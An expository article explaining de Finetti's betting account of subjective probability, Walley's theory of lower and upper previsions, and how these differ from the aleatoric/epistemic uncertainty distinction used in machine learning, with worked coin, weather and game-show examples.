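# Epistemic probability in de Finetti and Walley, and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning

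## Two meanings of "epistemic"

Epistemic probability is degree of belief, expressed as a number or a pair of numbers that measures how strongly someone believes something given the information they have. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed a theory of it from the late 1920s on, and the statistician Peter Walley generalised that theory in a 1991 book. Both measured belief by the prices at which a person would trade bets. Epistemic uncertainty is a newer term from engineering and machine learning, the field in which computer programs fit predictive models to data. It means the part of a prediction's uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge and that more data should reduce. Readers easily confuse the two terms because they share an adjective and much of their mathematics.

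Three coins illustrate the difference. Thorough testing has shown the first to be fair. Nobody has tested the second, which may favour heads or tails by any amount. The third has either two heads or two tails, and nobody present knows which. A person who has to give a probability that the next toss lands heads may well answer 1/2 for each coin. Her reason for the fair coin is the test record, but for the other two it is only that nothing she knows favours heads over tails.

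Machine-learning researchers would sort the coins differently. They would put all the uncertainty about the fair coin down to randomness, which no number of further tosses will remove, and all the uncertainty about the trick coin down to ignorance, since a single toss settles every later one. The untested coin has some of each. A long run of tosses would reveal its lean, but the next toss would still be a toss. (Researchers usually put figures on these shares with entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is.)

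### A degree of belief and a share of uncertainty

An epistemic probability is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, such as "the next toss lands heads". Writers contrast it with chance, a probability that is a property of the world, such as a coin's tendency to land heads. The trick coin's chance of heads is either 1 or 0, so anyone who answers 1/2 is stating an epistemic probability, not the chance. *Two faces of probability*, an online explainer from Understanding Uncertainty, describes a similar coin that is certainly biased, though nobody knows which way. On a subjective reading, heads has probability 1/2 because there is no reason to favour either side. On an objective reading, the probability is unknown, but it is definitely not 1/2.

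Epistemic uncertainty is a property of a prediction and has degrees. Researchers contrast it with aleatoric uncertainty, which they attribute to randomness in the data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be as unsure about the word as about the coin, but a dictionary can resolve only the uncertainty about the word, which means head. They also borrow a weather example from Kull and Flach. A forecaster can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50% on one day, but unsure of her best estimate of 20% for another day because she has little data. The 20% forecast has greater epistemic uncertainty, even though it is further from even odds.

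A person can work out which way to bet, and at what odds, from a probability of heads but not from an amount of epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty measures only how much the prediction could change with more data.

The line between ignorance and randomness depends on what one can measure. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, recalls that Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device in the 1960s that improved predictions of roulette, and used it successfully in casinos. A gambler without the device would see the spin of the wheel as pure randomness, but Thorp and Shannon could treat some of that randomness as missing information. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore irreducible only for a given set of inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point about models, noting that two overlapping classes may separate if a researcher adds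 a feature to the data.

In de Finetti's tradition, an epistemic probability can describe anything a person is unsure of, for whatever reason, including how a die will land, so it is not reserved for epistemic uncertainty. Fowlie (2026), *It's all in your head*, an article on the use of probability in particle physics, gives the example of a program that prints either 1 or 0. The program may be computing the 10,000th binary digit of pi, in which case it can print only one answer, or it may draw on a physical source of randomness. An observer who does not know how the program works is unsure in both cases, and in both her probability is her degree of belief. Fowlie quotes de Finetti as saying that it matters only that people cannot foresee the outcome with certainty, whether because they do not know the deterministic laws, because no such laws exist, or because they cannot do the calculation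 or get precise data.

Philosophers have a rule for known chances, a version of which is called the Principal Principle. In Höltgen's rough statement, people adopt a chance as their degree of belief once they learn it. This is one way to explain the 1/2 for the fair coin. De Finetti would have rejected this explanation because he denied that chances exist. He wrote "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST", meaning that it does not exist outside people's beliefs.

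*Measures of uncertainty in expert systems* (Walley, 1996) gives a medical example of how one degree of belief can combine uncertainty from several sources. A diagnostic program may draw on the recorded frequency of a disease, a specialist's judgement of how a symptom bears on it, and the user's doubts about the patient's symptoms. Walley asks whose uncertainty the combined figure measures. He answers that the program builds a model that the user, who has to act on it, may adopt as a model of his own uncertainty.

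Some writers use the term more narrowly. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017), a paper on the risk of collisions in orbit, uses "epistemic probability" only for probabilities that represent epistemic uncertainty, and "aleatory probability" for those that represent random variation. Under this definition, the 1/2 for the fair coin is not an epistemic probability. Readers from engineering may expect this narrower sense, but de Finetti's and Walley's work makes sense only under the broader one.

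### The basic terms of probability

An *event* either happens or does not, and mathematically it is a set of possible outcomes. In *A gentle introduction to imprecise probability models and their behavioural interpretation*, Gert de Cooman asks an audience in Lugano whether he had travelled there by plane, car or train. The event "he did not fly" is the set containing car and train. The journey was over, so no randomness remained, but his listeners could still have degrees of belief about how he had travelled.

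Suppose a listener gives probability 1/2 to the plane and 1/4 each to the car and the train. An *expectation* is the average of a quantity's possible values, with each value weighted by its probability. De Cooman describes a gamble, an uncertain reward whose size depends on the outcome, that loses 3 units if he flew, gains 2 if he drove and gains 5 if he took the train. For this listener its expectation is

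1/2 × (−3) + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 5 = 0.25.

De Finetti's name for an expectation is "prevision", and he read it as a fair price.

A *conditional probability* is the probability of one event on the supposition that another occurs. To find it, one divides the probability that both occur by the probability of the event one is supposing:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

If the listener supposes that de Cooman did not fly, her probability for the train goes from 1/4 to (1/4) / (1/2) = 1/2.

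*Bayes' rule* turns a conditional probability round. From the probability of some evidence given a hypothesis, it yields the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence:

P(hypothesis given evidence) = P(evidence given hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence).

The *prior* is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence comes in, and the *posterior* is its probability afterwards. In statistics and machine learning, the hypotheses are often values of a *model parameter*, a number that helps determine a model's predictions, such as a coin's chance of heads.

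The untested coin gives a worked case. Say, to keep the arithmetic short, that its chance of heads is 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and that a person's prior puts 1/3 on each value. Her probability of heads is the average of the three values, 1/2. Now one toss comes up heads. She multiplies each prior by the chance of heads at that value and rescales the results so that they sum to 1, which gives posteriors of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Her probability of heads on the next toss is then

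1/6 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 7/12,

or about 0.58. If the fair coin had landed heads, she would have stayed at 1/2. If the trick coin had, she would have gone to 1.

All of these figures are epistemic probabilities. A person gives the same probability for the next toss of either coin, but her degrees of belief about the two coins differ in how far she would revise them after seeing more tosses. Whether this difference matters to her depends on her options. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesians (people who use probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them by Bayes' rule) often argue that someone who must decide now may have no use for knowing where her uncertainty comes from. Hüllermeier and Waegeman answer that people can often refuse to decide, wait, or collect data first. A person who has to bet once on each coin immediately has no reason to treat them differently.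 If she can buy a trial toss first, it is worth nothing for the fair coin and a great deal for the trick coin.

### Where the words come from

"Epistemic" comes from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge, and "aleatory" from the Latin *alea*, a dice game. The distinction is much older than these names for it. In *The Emergence of Probability*, a philosophical history first published in 1975, Hacking (2006) dates the modern concept of probability to about 1660 and calls it "essentially dual", since it concerns both degrees of belief and devices that tend to produce stable long-run frequencies. Before then, a "probable" opinion was one that an authority or respected judge approved.

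Hacking's chapter *Duality* (2006) describes the decade's work on probability. Christiaan Huygens published the first probability textbook in 1657. In 1662 the *Port Royal Logic* became the first book to mention numerical measurement of something called probability. Leibniz, then an adolescent law student, wanted to apply such numbers to legal problems, while the London merchant John Graunt drew statistical inferences from records of deaths. Leibniz's project mostly concerned belief and Graunt's mostly concerned frequency, but they worked within a few years of each other, and the same vocabulary came to be used for both. Höltgen, following Hacking, also finds the distinction in the nineteenth century, when Poisson and Cournot separated *chance* from *probabilité*.

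According to Shells and Pebbles' *On Hacking's Emergence of Probability* (2016), Hacking's first book, published in 1965, left him dissatisfied with the usual failure to separate aleatory from "epistemological" probability. Walley distinguished aleatory from epistemic probabilities in his 1991 book, *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, and his successors commonly do the same. For De Cooman, aleatory probabilities are physical properties or dispositions, while epistemic probabilities model knowledge and represent the strength of beliefs.

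Risk engineers applied "aleatory" and "epistemic" to uncertainty rather than probability, and sorted cases by whether more information would reduce the uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman cite Hora (1996) and Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) for the pair of terms. *On the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty* (Aguirre, Sallak and colleagues, 2013) describes the distinction as widely accepted in reliability and risk analysis. It suits engineers, who can test a batch of steel to learn its strength but cannot make the wind less variable. Hacking and Walley used the adjectives for two ways of understanding a probability, whereas the engineers used them for two components of what is unknown, which one might hope to measure separately and add up.

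Machine learning took its meaning of "epistemic" from engineering. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) find the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" in work by Lawrence in 2012 and by Senge and colleagues in 2014. They say the terms became popular through Yarin Gal's work of 2016 and 2017, including a 2017 paper with Alex Kendall on computer vision. One reason for the interest was that neural networks can be very confident and still wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with an image classifier that gives the label "stone wall" with 87.63% certainty.

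The uncertain agent is also different: for de Finetti it is a person who will stand by her bets, whereas for Hüllermeier and Waegeman "the agent is a learning algorithm". Bickford Smith and colleagues think machine learning's current usage of the term is incoherent. The informal meaning of "epistemic uncertainty" is fairly stable, but researchers have given it competing formal definitions, based on densities, information and variance. They also often blur the distinction between a model's predictions and the process that generated the data.

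### Personal and logical versions

Epistemic probability has a personal version and a logical version. In the personal version, two people with the same information may hold different degrees of belief, as long as each person's own beliefs are consistent. In the logical version, evidence supports a conclusion to a definite degree, and anyone who believes it more or less strongly than that has made a mistake. Psillos and Stergiou (2024), in *Probability and Induction*, treat the two separately, with the economist John Maynard Keynes and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap on the logical side. A logical theorist can hold that 1/2 is the only correct probability of heads for the untested coin, since the evidence is the same for heads as for tails, whereas a personalist can say only that 1/2 is allowed and that somebody who answers 0.6 has broken no rule yet. In practice, authors mix the two versions.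 Fowlie calls probability a "rational degree of belief", which suggests the logical version, but calls uncertainty "personal and subjective" in the same discussion.

De Finetti was a personalist and called probability "subjective", as in the title of his 1931 paper *Sul significato soggettivo della probabilità* ("On the subjective meaning of probability"), which Vicig and Seidenfeld discuss in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* (2011). Later writers apply the label "epistemic" to his kind of probability. Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, for instance, places Walley's theory within the subjective approach and mentions "epistemic probability" as another name for that interpretation. "Subjective" is more exact for de Finetti, because his probabilities always belong to a particular person, and he proposed to find them out from the bets that person would accept.

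## De Finetti: degrees of belief as fair prices

De Finetti needed a way to measure belief in order to treat it as a number. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, had the same problem. Ramsey considered measuring a belief by how strongly a person feels it, but rejected this because "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted". For example, people eat bread without feeling strongly that it will not poison them. Ramsey instead looked at how far a person will act on a belief, and both men chose bets as the test. Gillies (2000), in *The subjective theory*, dates Ramsey's paper to 1926 and de Finetti's first full account to April 1928, and concludes that they worked independently.

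### Naming a price

Suppose a psychologist wants to know how strongly a woman believes that it will rain tomorrow. He shows her a ticket that pays €1 if it rains and nothing if it does not, and asks her to name a price. He then decides whether she must buy or sell tickets at that price, and how many. She has to name the price before she knows his choice. Otherwise she would name a low price if she were going to buy and a high one if she were going to sell. Gillies compares her to a share dealer whose customer asks what a BP share is worth without saying whether he wants to buy or sell.

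Let p be her price for a ticket on an event A, and let I_A be 1 if A happens and 0 if it does not. If S is the number of tickets, her gain is

S(I_A − p).

She buys if S is positive and sells if S is negative. Suppose her price for rain is 0.7. If the psychologist sets S at 10, she pays €7, so she gains €3 if it rains and loses €7 if it stays dry. If he sets S at −10, she receives €7, so she loses €3 if it rains and gains €7 if it stays dry. By naming 0.7 she has declared both deals fair, and de Finetti takes 0.7 as her probability of rain.

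The method works for any gamble X, not only for tickets that pay 1 or 0. In Wheeler's description in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, the bettor names a price μ for X and agrees to accept any bet of the form c(X − μ), where her opponent chooses c, which can be positive or negative. The price μ is her *prevision* of X. Textbooks usually define expectations from probabilities, but de Finetti started from previsions and defined a probability as the prevision of a gamble that pays 1 or 0.

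De Finetti used to try this out by asking his students for prices on Italian football matches, and he invited the porter to join in. According to Gillies, the porter nearly always did best because he knew the most about football.

### From sure loss to the rules of probability

Prices can together guarantee a loss even if none does so alone. Suppose the woman names 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain. Her opponent makes her buy one ticket of each kind, for €1.10. Exactly one will pay, so she gets €1 back and loses €0.10 whatever the weather. If she had named 0.6 and 0.3, he would have made her sell both. She would have received €0.90 and paid out €1, again losing €0.10.

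Gamblers call a set of bets that is sure to lose money a Dutch book. De Finetti called prices *coherent* if no finite set of bets at those prices is a Dutch book. The ordinary rules of probability follow from this one requirement.

**Probabilities lie between 0 and 1.** If her price for a ticket is above €1, her opponent makes her buy it, and she loses money because it never pays more than €1. If her price is below €0, he makes her sell it, so she pays him to take a ticket on which she may have to pay another €1.

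**A certain event has probability 1.** A ticket on a certain event always pays €1, so her gain is S(1 − p). Unless p is 1, the opponent can choose the sign of S so that she loses.

**Probabilities of exclusive events add.** Let A and B be events that cannot both happen, and let C be the event that one or other of them does. Call her prices a, b and c. A ticket on A and a ticket on B together pay exactly what a ticket on C pays, so I_A + I_B = I_C. The opponent sets a stake of S on A, S on B and −S on C. Her total gain is

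S(I_A − a) + S(I_B − b) − S(I_C − c) = S(c − a − b).

The indicators cancel, so the result does not depend on what happens. If c is smaller than a + b, a positive S gives her a sure loss, and if c is larger, a negative S does. She avoids a sure loss only if c = a + b. In an example from Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone has prices of 0.4 and 0.2 for two exclusive events but 0.5 for their union. He buys bets on the two events for 0.60 in total, sells an equivalent bet on their union for 0.50, and loses 0.10.

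Adding one event at a time extends the rule to any finite number of exclusive events. The argument does not cover infinitely many events, because the opponent may combine only finitely many bets.

**Conditional probabilities multiply.** A conditional bet on E given F is an ordinary bet on E, except that both sides get their money back if F does not happen. Let r be her price for this bet, f her price for F, and q her price for G, the event that E and F both happen. The opponent makes her buy one ticket on G, sell one conditional ticket, and sell r tickets on F. Her gain is

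(I_G − q) − I_F(I_E − r) − r(I_F − f) = rf − q.

The indicators cancel again. If q is larger than rf, she loses, and if q is smaller, the opponent reverses every bet and she loses again. She avoids a loss only if q = rf, which is the usual formula for conditional probability multiplied out. Andrei Kolmogorov, whose axioms most textbooks follow, made that formula a definition. Gillies prefers de Finetti's treatment, in which the formula has to be proved.

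Conversely, prices that obey these rules never lead to a sure loss. Her average gain from a single bet S(I_A − p), with each outcome weighted by its probability, is S(p − p) = 0. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so her gain from any finite package of bets at her prices also averages zero and therefore cannot be negative in every outcome.

Prices for events also fix the prices of more complicated gambles. De Cooman's gamble on his journey to Lugano is worth the same as −3 tickets on the plane, 2 on the car and 5 on the train. His listener must therefore price it at its expectation, 0.25, or an opponent can make a certain profit by trading the gamble against the tickets.

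### A penalty instead of an opponent

De Finetti later came to distrust the opponent in this scheme. The opponent may be better informed or shrewder, and someone who suspects as much has a reason to shade her price. In one of his last papers he wrote that betting "does not pertain to probability but to the Theory of Games". He preferred a rule with no second player. The woman announces a number d for each event, and once the outcome is known she pays a penalty of

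(I_A − d)²

for each, added up over all the events. This is essentially the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade predictions. According to Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, de Finetti's version also divides each difference by a constant, to keep the sums of money in a suitable range.

If her probability for the event is p, the penalty she expects is

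p(1 − d)² + (1 − p)d² = (d − p)² + p(1 − p).

This is smallest when d equals p, so by her own lights she does best to announce what she believes.

The penalty also gives a second test of coherence. A set of numbers is coherent if no other set would give a smaller penalty in every case. The earlier prices of 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain fail this test. If it rains, her penalty is 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41, and if it stays dry, it is 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61. Announcing 0.55 and 0.45 instead would have lowered the penalty by 0.005 either way, to 0.405 or 0.605.

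Geometry explains why the penalty and the bets lead to the same constraints on her numbers. Her two numbers are the coordinates of a point on a graph. Rain is the point (1, 0), a dry day is the point (0, 1), and her penalty is the squared distance from her point to the actual outcome. Pairs of probabilities that add up to 1 lie on the line segment between these two outcomes. If her point is off the segment, moving to the nearest point on it brings her closer to both ends. If her point is on the segment, any move takes her further from at least one end. With more events, the segment becomes the set of all weighted averages of the possible outcomes, which are exactly the assignments that obey the rules of probability, and the same reasoning applies. The opponent can also read his bets off the graph. The shortest path from (0.6, 0.5) to the segment lowers both numbers equally, so he makes her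 buy equal numbers of both tickets.

Berkovitz points out that the penalty measures a person's degrees of belief accurately only if they are coherent. A woman who believed in rain to degree 0.6 and in no rain to degree 0.5 would minimise her expected penalty by announcing 0.6/1.1, or about 0.545, for rain, so her announcement would hide her incoherence.

### What a few prices leave open

Suppose the woman has priced rain at 0.7 and strong wind at 0.6, but has not thought about getting both. Call her price for both x. The addition rule then fixes the rest:

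| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Rain and wind | x |
| Rain only | 0.7 − x |
| Wind only | 0.6 − x |
| Neither | x − 0.3 |

None of these can be negative, so x must lie between 0.3 and 0.6. If she names 0.2, her opponent makes her buy a rain ticket and a wind ticket for €1.30 in total and sell him a ticket on both for €0.20. This costs her a net €1.10, and she gets back at most €1 whatever the weather.

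De Finetti's *fundamental theorem of prevision* generalises the example. Given coherent prices for any collection of events, the coherent prices for a further event form an interval, which may be a single number. One finds the ends of the interval by comparing the new ticket with combinations of cash and tickets already priced. A ticket on both rain and wind never pays less than a rain ticket plus a wind ticket minus €1 in cash, so its price must be at least 0.7 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.3. It never pays more than a wind ticket, so its price can be at most 0.6.

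Vicig and Seidenfeld report that de Finetti took an interval of this kind to mean only that the starting prices do not determine a value, not that the event has an indeterminate probability. The woman still has to choose a value. If she thinks wind and rain are independent, she will say 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and if she thinks storms usually bring both, she will say more.

### "Probability does not exist"

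De Finetti's slogan comes from the preface to his *Theory of Probability* (1974). In the passage, reprinted in Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)*, he compares belief in objective probability to belief in phlogiston, the cosmic ether, and fairies and witches. He did not dispute that people have degrees of belief, or that some coins land heads about half the time, but he denied that there is any further quantity, in the coin or in the world, for a degree of belief to estimate.

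It follows that nobody can be ignorant of a probability in the way that one can be ignorant of a distance. *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability* (de Finetti, 1951), from two decades earlier, describes prior probabilities as expressions of a person's own belief, "which cannot be unknown to oneself". De Finetti compares trying to get probabilities from frequencies alone, without starting from anyone's beliefs, to trying to build a perpetual-motion machine. He also criticizes the rule that someone without an opinion should give every possibility the same probability, remarking that not knowing the temperature is different from believing that it is zero degrees.

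This also separates de Finetti from those who hold the logical version of epistemic probability. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST"*, contrasts him on this point with the physicist E. T. Jaynes, whose view of probability Costa describes as a form of epistemic objectivity.

The betting argument does not prove that chances are a fiction. Someone who believes in chances can accept the proofs above and add that some coherent prices are closer to the true chance than others. De Finetti argued instead that the notion of chance is unnecessary, and that nobody had explained it without tacitly relying on belief. He also insisted that people should give probabilities only to events that someone could in some sense check. Berkovitz connects this requirement with the bets, since nobody can lose a bet that can never be settled, and coherence then does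 not constrain its price.

### Problems with the bets

The price a person will pay for a bet can badly misrepresent her degree of belief, because people do not value money evenly. Schwarz cites Daniel Bernoulli's proposal that the value of a sum of money grows with its logarithm, so that each doubling of a person's wealth is worth the same to her. Suppose such a person believes to degree 1/2 that it will rain. If all she owns is €1, she will pay at most about €0.38 for a ticket that pays €1 if it rains, because losing money would hurt her more than winning the same amount would help. If she owns €1,000, she will pay up to €0.4999.

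De Finetti's defence relies on that difference. He thought that money is close enough to linear in value "within the limits of 'everyday affairs'", where no bet changes a person's fortunes much. Ramsey had already seen that very small stakes spoil the measurement too, because people cannot be bothered with trifles. He therefore measured stakes in *utility*, the value that a person places on an outcome. Gillies thinks this solution is worse than the problem, since he doubts that anyone can put an hour's swimming and an hour's reading on one scale. He would look for a sum of money that is small for the person in question but large enough to make her think. De Finetti wavered, and by 1964 he allowed that a formulation like Ramsey's might be better.

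Small stakes do not remove every such difficulty, because the proofs assume that a package of bets is worth the sum of its parts. Berkovitz gives a standard counterexample, in which two bets each pay $1 and a bus ticket costs $2. Someone who wants to get home has almost no use for either prize alone but values the two together a good deal.

People may also refuse to bet. De Finetti's scheme forbids this, and he knew how artificial that was. In a 1962 paper with the statistician Leonard Savage, he conceded that nobody is actually willing to take every bet the theory demands. The prices belong to an idealised agent, or to a real one who has thought hard enough about the question. In 1931 he had similarly written of replacing his own "vague, elusive mood" with that of a fictitious agent who has no trouble grading beliefs. He thought physics did this too, since physicists calculate as if lengths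 had exact values. This reply is reasonable up to a point, but it makes the claim that a person cannot be ignorant of her own probabilities seem somewhat overstated. The claim is true of the fictitious agent, but a real person may have no idea whether her probability is 0.6 or 0.7.

Placing a bet can affect the event it is about. Schwarz is quite confident that he will buy no bets today, but he would be foolish to pay even £0.10 for a ticket that pays £1 if he buys none, because buying it would make it worthless. Replacing the opponent with a penalty does not fully solve this problem, because announcing a probability can also affect events. A central banker who announced a high probability of a bank run might start one.

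Schwarz concludes that the betting definition is indefensible. Berkovitz answers that de Finetti used the word "definition" but never meant it in the philosophers' sense. A bet can measure a belief badly without casting doubt on the belief, just as a thermometer can give a bad reading without casting doubt on temperature. De Finetti's own worries about shrewd opponents and the value of money also make sense only if the belief exists before anyone measures it. This view seems right, and it answers most of the objections above. But if betting is just a way of measuring beliefs, a sure loss shows that the measurements conflict, and we still need an explanation of what is wrong with the beliefs.

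Ramsey's explanation was that a person who breaks the rules values the same thing differently depending on how it is described. The woman with prices of 0.6 and 0.5 will pay €1.10 for a pair of tickets that she can see is worth exactly €1, and her prices are inconsistent even if nobody ever exploits them. On Berkovitz's reading, de Finetti instead valued coherence because incoherent beliefs are worse tools for coping with uncertainty. Berkovitz uses this to answer the philosopher Alan Hájek, who observed that incoherent prices can also bring a person sure gains if a generous opponent takes the other side. Berkovitz replies that someone with coherent beliefs can accept the generous offers too, without accepting the ones that guarantee a loss.

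### Beliefs and frequencies

Coherence does not require beliefs to match what happens. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.9 and dry weather 0.1 every day for 100 days, and it rains on 30 of them. If an opponent sold her a ticket each morning for €0.90 that paid €1 if it rained, she would have paid €90 and got back €30. She was still coherent, because it could have rained every day, so the loss was never certain.

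Critics reject this. Hájek calls the result "a permissive epistemology" because it allows beliefs most people would call crazy. The statistician R. A. Fisher complained that such probabilities measure "merely psychological tendencies" and are useless to science. De Finetti agreed that they are psychological, and added that no result can refute a probabilistic theory, since such a theory rules out no possible result, though one that keeps doing badly may be worth replacing.

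De Finetti thought some coherent numbers were better than others. Berkovitz collects passages in which he tells people to use all the information they have, to imagine how things might go, and to ask why others disagree. He warned against assuming that a subjective number takes no effort, and equally against letting a standard procedure supply it. The quadratic penalty also gives the forecaster some incentive to be accurate. Her average penalty for rain over the 100 days is 0.57, whereas a constant forecast of 0.3 would have given her 0.21, the lowest average any constant forecast could have achieved.

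The critics are right about coherence, but they misjudge de Finetti, who asked for more than coherence. His additions were advice about judgement, though, and an opponent cannot force a sure loss on someone for ignoring that advice, as he can on someone whose prices are incoherent. De Finetti relied mainly on evidence to bring people into agreement. He pointed out in 1951 that, under mild restrictions on what people believe at the start, their conclusions draw closer as their experience grows. The restrictions are needed because, as Berkovitz notes, some starting opinions are so far apart that no amount of new information will bring them together.

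## Walley: separate buying and selling prices

De Finetti's bettor has to buy or sell at the price she names, whichever her opponent prefers. If she refuses to pay €0.65 for a ticket on rain, de Finetti infers that she would gladly sell one at that price. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* on imprecise probabilities, C. A. B. Smith questioned this inference in 1961. A person who knows little about the weather may not want to buy or sell at that price, so Smith let her name one price for buying and another for selling. Peter Williams built a general theory on the idea in a 1975 report, and Walley developed it at length in his 1991 book. Vicig and Seidenfeld write that de Finetti read Smith's paper and disliked it, and that Williams's report was not published until 2007.

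### Lower and upper previsions

Suppose the woman will pay up to €0.60 for a ticket that pays €1 if it rains, and will sell one for €0.70 or more. At prices in between she may refuse to trade.

Her *lower prevision* of a gamble X, written L(X), is her highest buying price. Strictly, she will buy at any price below L(X), and may or may not buy at L(X) itself. Her *upper prevision*, U(X), is her lowest selling price. She will sell at any price above U(X), and may or may not sell at U(X) itself. If the gamble is a ticket on an event, these prices are the event's *lower probability* and *upper probability*. Her lower and upper probabilities for rain are 0.6 and 0.7, and the gap between them is her imprecision.

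Each kind of price determines the other. If she sells a rain ticket for €0.70, she gains €0.70 on a dry day and loses €0.30 on a wet one. She would get exactly the same result by buying a ticket on no rain for €0.30. In general, selling X for a price is the same as buying −X for minus that price, so

U(X) = −L(−X), and for an event, U(A) = 1 − L(not A).

De Cooman reads the lower probability as a measure of the evidence for an event and the upper probability as a measure of the lack of evidence against it. Someone with no evidence either way can set them at 0 and 1, which commits her to nothing.

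### Sure loss and incoherence

In de Finetti's scheme, prices of 0.6 for rain and 0.3 for no rain led to a sure loss, because the opponent could make the woman sell both tickets. If these are only buying prices, they do not lead to a sure loss, because he can no longer make her sell. Buying prices of 0.6 and 0.5 still do, because he can make her buy both tickets.

Her lower previsions *avoid sure loss* if no finite package of purchases loses money in every outcome. For any gambles X₁, …, Xₙ that she has priced, and any stakes λ₁, …, λₙ that are not negative, this requires

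sup Σ λₖ(Xₖ − L(Xₖ)) ≥ 0.

Here "sup" (supremum) means the largest value over all outcomes, or the least upper bound if there is no largest value. De Finetti's condition is the same except that his stakes can also be negative.

Miranda illustrates this with Jack, a game-show contestant who will draw a ball from an urn. The main prize pays €10,000 for a green ball, €5,000 for red and nothing for black. A side prize pays nothing for green, €5,000 for red and €9,000 for black. If Jack is willing to pay €5,000 for the main prize and €5,500 for the side prize, he faces a sure loss, because he would spend €10,500 on two prizes that together never pay more than €10,000.

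After reconsidering, Jack will pay up to €5,000 for the main prize and up to €4,000 for the side prize, and he will sell the side prize for €6,000 or more. The last row of the table shows a deal he has not agreed to.

| Deal | Green | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy main prize for €5,000 | +5,000 | 0 | −5,000 |
| Buy side prize for €4,000 | −4,000 | +1,000 | +5,000 |
| Sell side prize for €6,000 | +6,000 | +1,000 | −3,000 |
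| Sell side prize for €5,000 | +5,000 | 0 | −4,000 |

None of the deals Jack has agreed to loses money if the ball is red, so no combination of them is sure to lose. But selling the side prize for €5,000 is never worse for him than buying the main prize for €5,000, and is better if the ball is black. Since he accepts the purchase, he should also accept the sale, so his selling price of €6,000 is too high by his own standards.

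Walley's *coherence* rules out this fault as well as sure loss. It requires that, for any priced gambles X₀, X₁, …, Xₙ and any stakes that are not negative,

sup [Σ λₖ(Xₖ − L(Xₖ)) − λ₀(X₀ − L(X₀))] ≥ 0.

If the condition fails and λ₀ is zero, she faces a sure loss. If λ₀ is not zero, she could pay slightly more than L(X₀) for X₀ and still do better than with a package she already accepts, so L(X₀) is not really her highest price. For Jack, the package is buying the main prize, and X₀ is minus the side prize, for which his buying price is −€6,000. Subtracting the third row of the table from the first leaves −1,000, −1,000 and −2,000, which are all negative, so his prices are incoherent.

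De Cooman compares avoiding sure loss to logical consistency, and coherence to accepting everything that follows from one's beliefs. Jack's incoherence is the milder fault because he can lose only an opportunity. He would turn down €5,500 for the side prize, although his other prices commit him to accepting it. De Finetti did not need a separate condition for such cases, because he would have required Jack to buy the side prize at €6,000 as well as sell it at that price. An opponent could then have made Jack buy both prizes for €11,000, at a sure loss of at least €1,000.

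### Three axioms

Coherence takes a simpler form if a person has priced a *linear space* of gambles, meaning a collection that contains every sum and every multiple of its members. Her lower previsions are then coherent exactly when, for all gambles X and Y in the space and every positive number λ:

- L(X) ≥ inf X, so she will pay at least the least that X can return.
- L(λX) = λL(X), so her price scales with the stake.
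- L(X + Y) ≥ L(X) + L(Y), so she will pay at least as much for a bundle as for its parts.

The bundle can be worth more to the woman than its parts are separately, because their risks may cancel. She will pay €0.60 for a ticket on rain and €0.30 for one on no rain, but the two together are certain to return €1, so she should pay up to €1 for the pair.

Upper previsions obey the opposite inequality, U(X + Y) ≤ U(X) + U(Y), because U(X) = −L(−X). If her buying and selling prices for every gamble X are the same price, P(X), then both inequalities apply to P, so P(X + Y) = P(X) + P(Y), which is de Finetti's addition rule. His coherent previsions are therefore the coherent lower previsions of someone whose buying and selling prices never differ. Miranda nevertheless denies that Walley's whole theory generalises de Finetti's, partly because Walley also requires conglomerability, a condition on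 infinite partitions that de Finetti rejected.

### Desirable gambles

Prices are not the only possible starting point. One can instead ask which gambles a person would accept for nothing, since buying X for a price μ is the same as accepting the gamble X − μ. If D is the set of gambles she finds *desirable*, then

L(X) = sup {μ : X − μ is in D}.

*Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (Walley, 1999) calls a person's set of acceptable gambles coherent if it obeys four rules. The person accepts any gamble that might win and cannot lose, and rejects any gamble that might lose and cannot win. If she accepts a gamble, she also accepts every positive multiple of it, and if she accepts two gambles, she also accepts their sum. The rules for multiples and sums raise the same difficulty over the value of money as de Finetti's theory, so writers in this tradition usually state the payoffs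 in utility.

With only two outcomes, one can draw these sets on a graph. Let r be a gamble's payoff if it rains and d its payoff if it stays dry. Someone in de Finetti's scheme with a probability of 0.7 for rain accepts every gamble for which 0.7r + 0.3d is positive, which is everything on one side of a straight line. The woman with prices of 0.6 and 0.7 has to accept a gamble only if

0.6r + 0.4d > 0 and 0.7r + 0.3d > 0,

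or if it cannot lose and might win. These gambles form a wedge. Someone who knows nothing about the weather need accept only gambles that cannot lose, which is a narrower wedge still. Wheeler draws the corresponding cones in three dimensions, for a tossed soup can that may land on its top, bottom or side.

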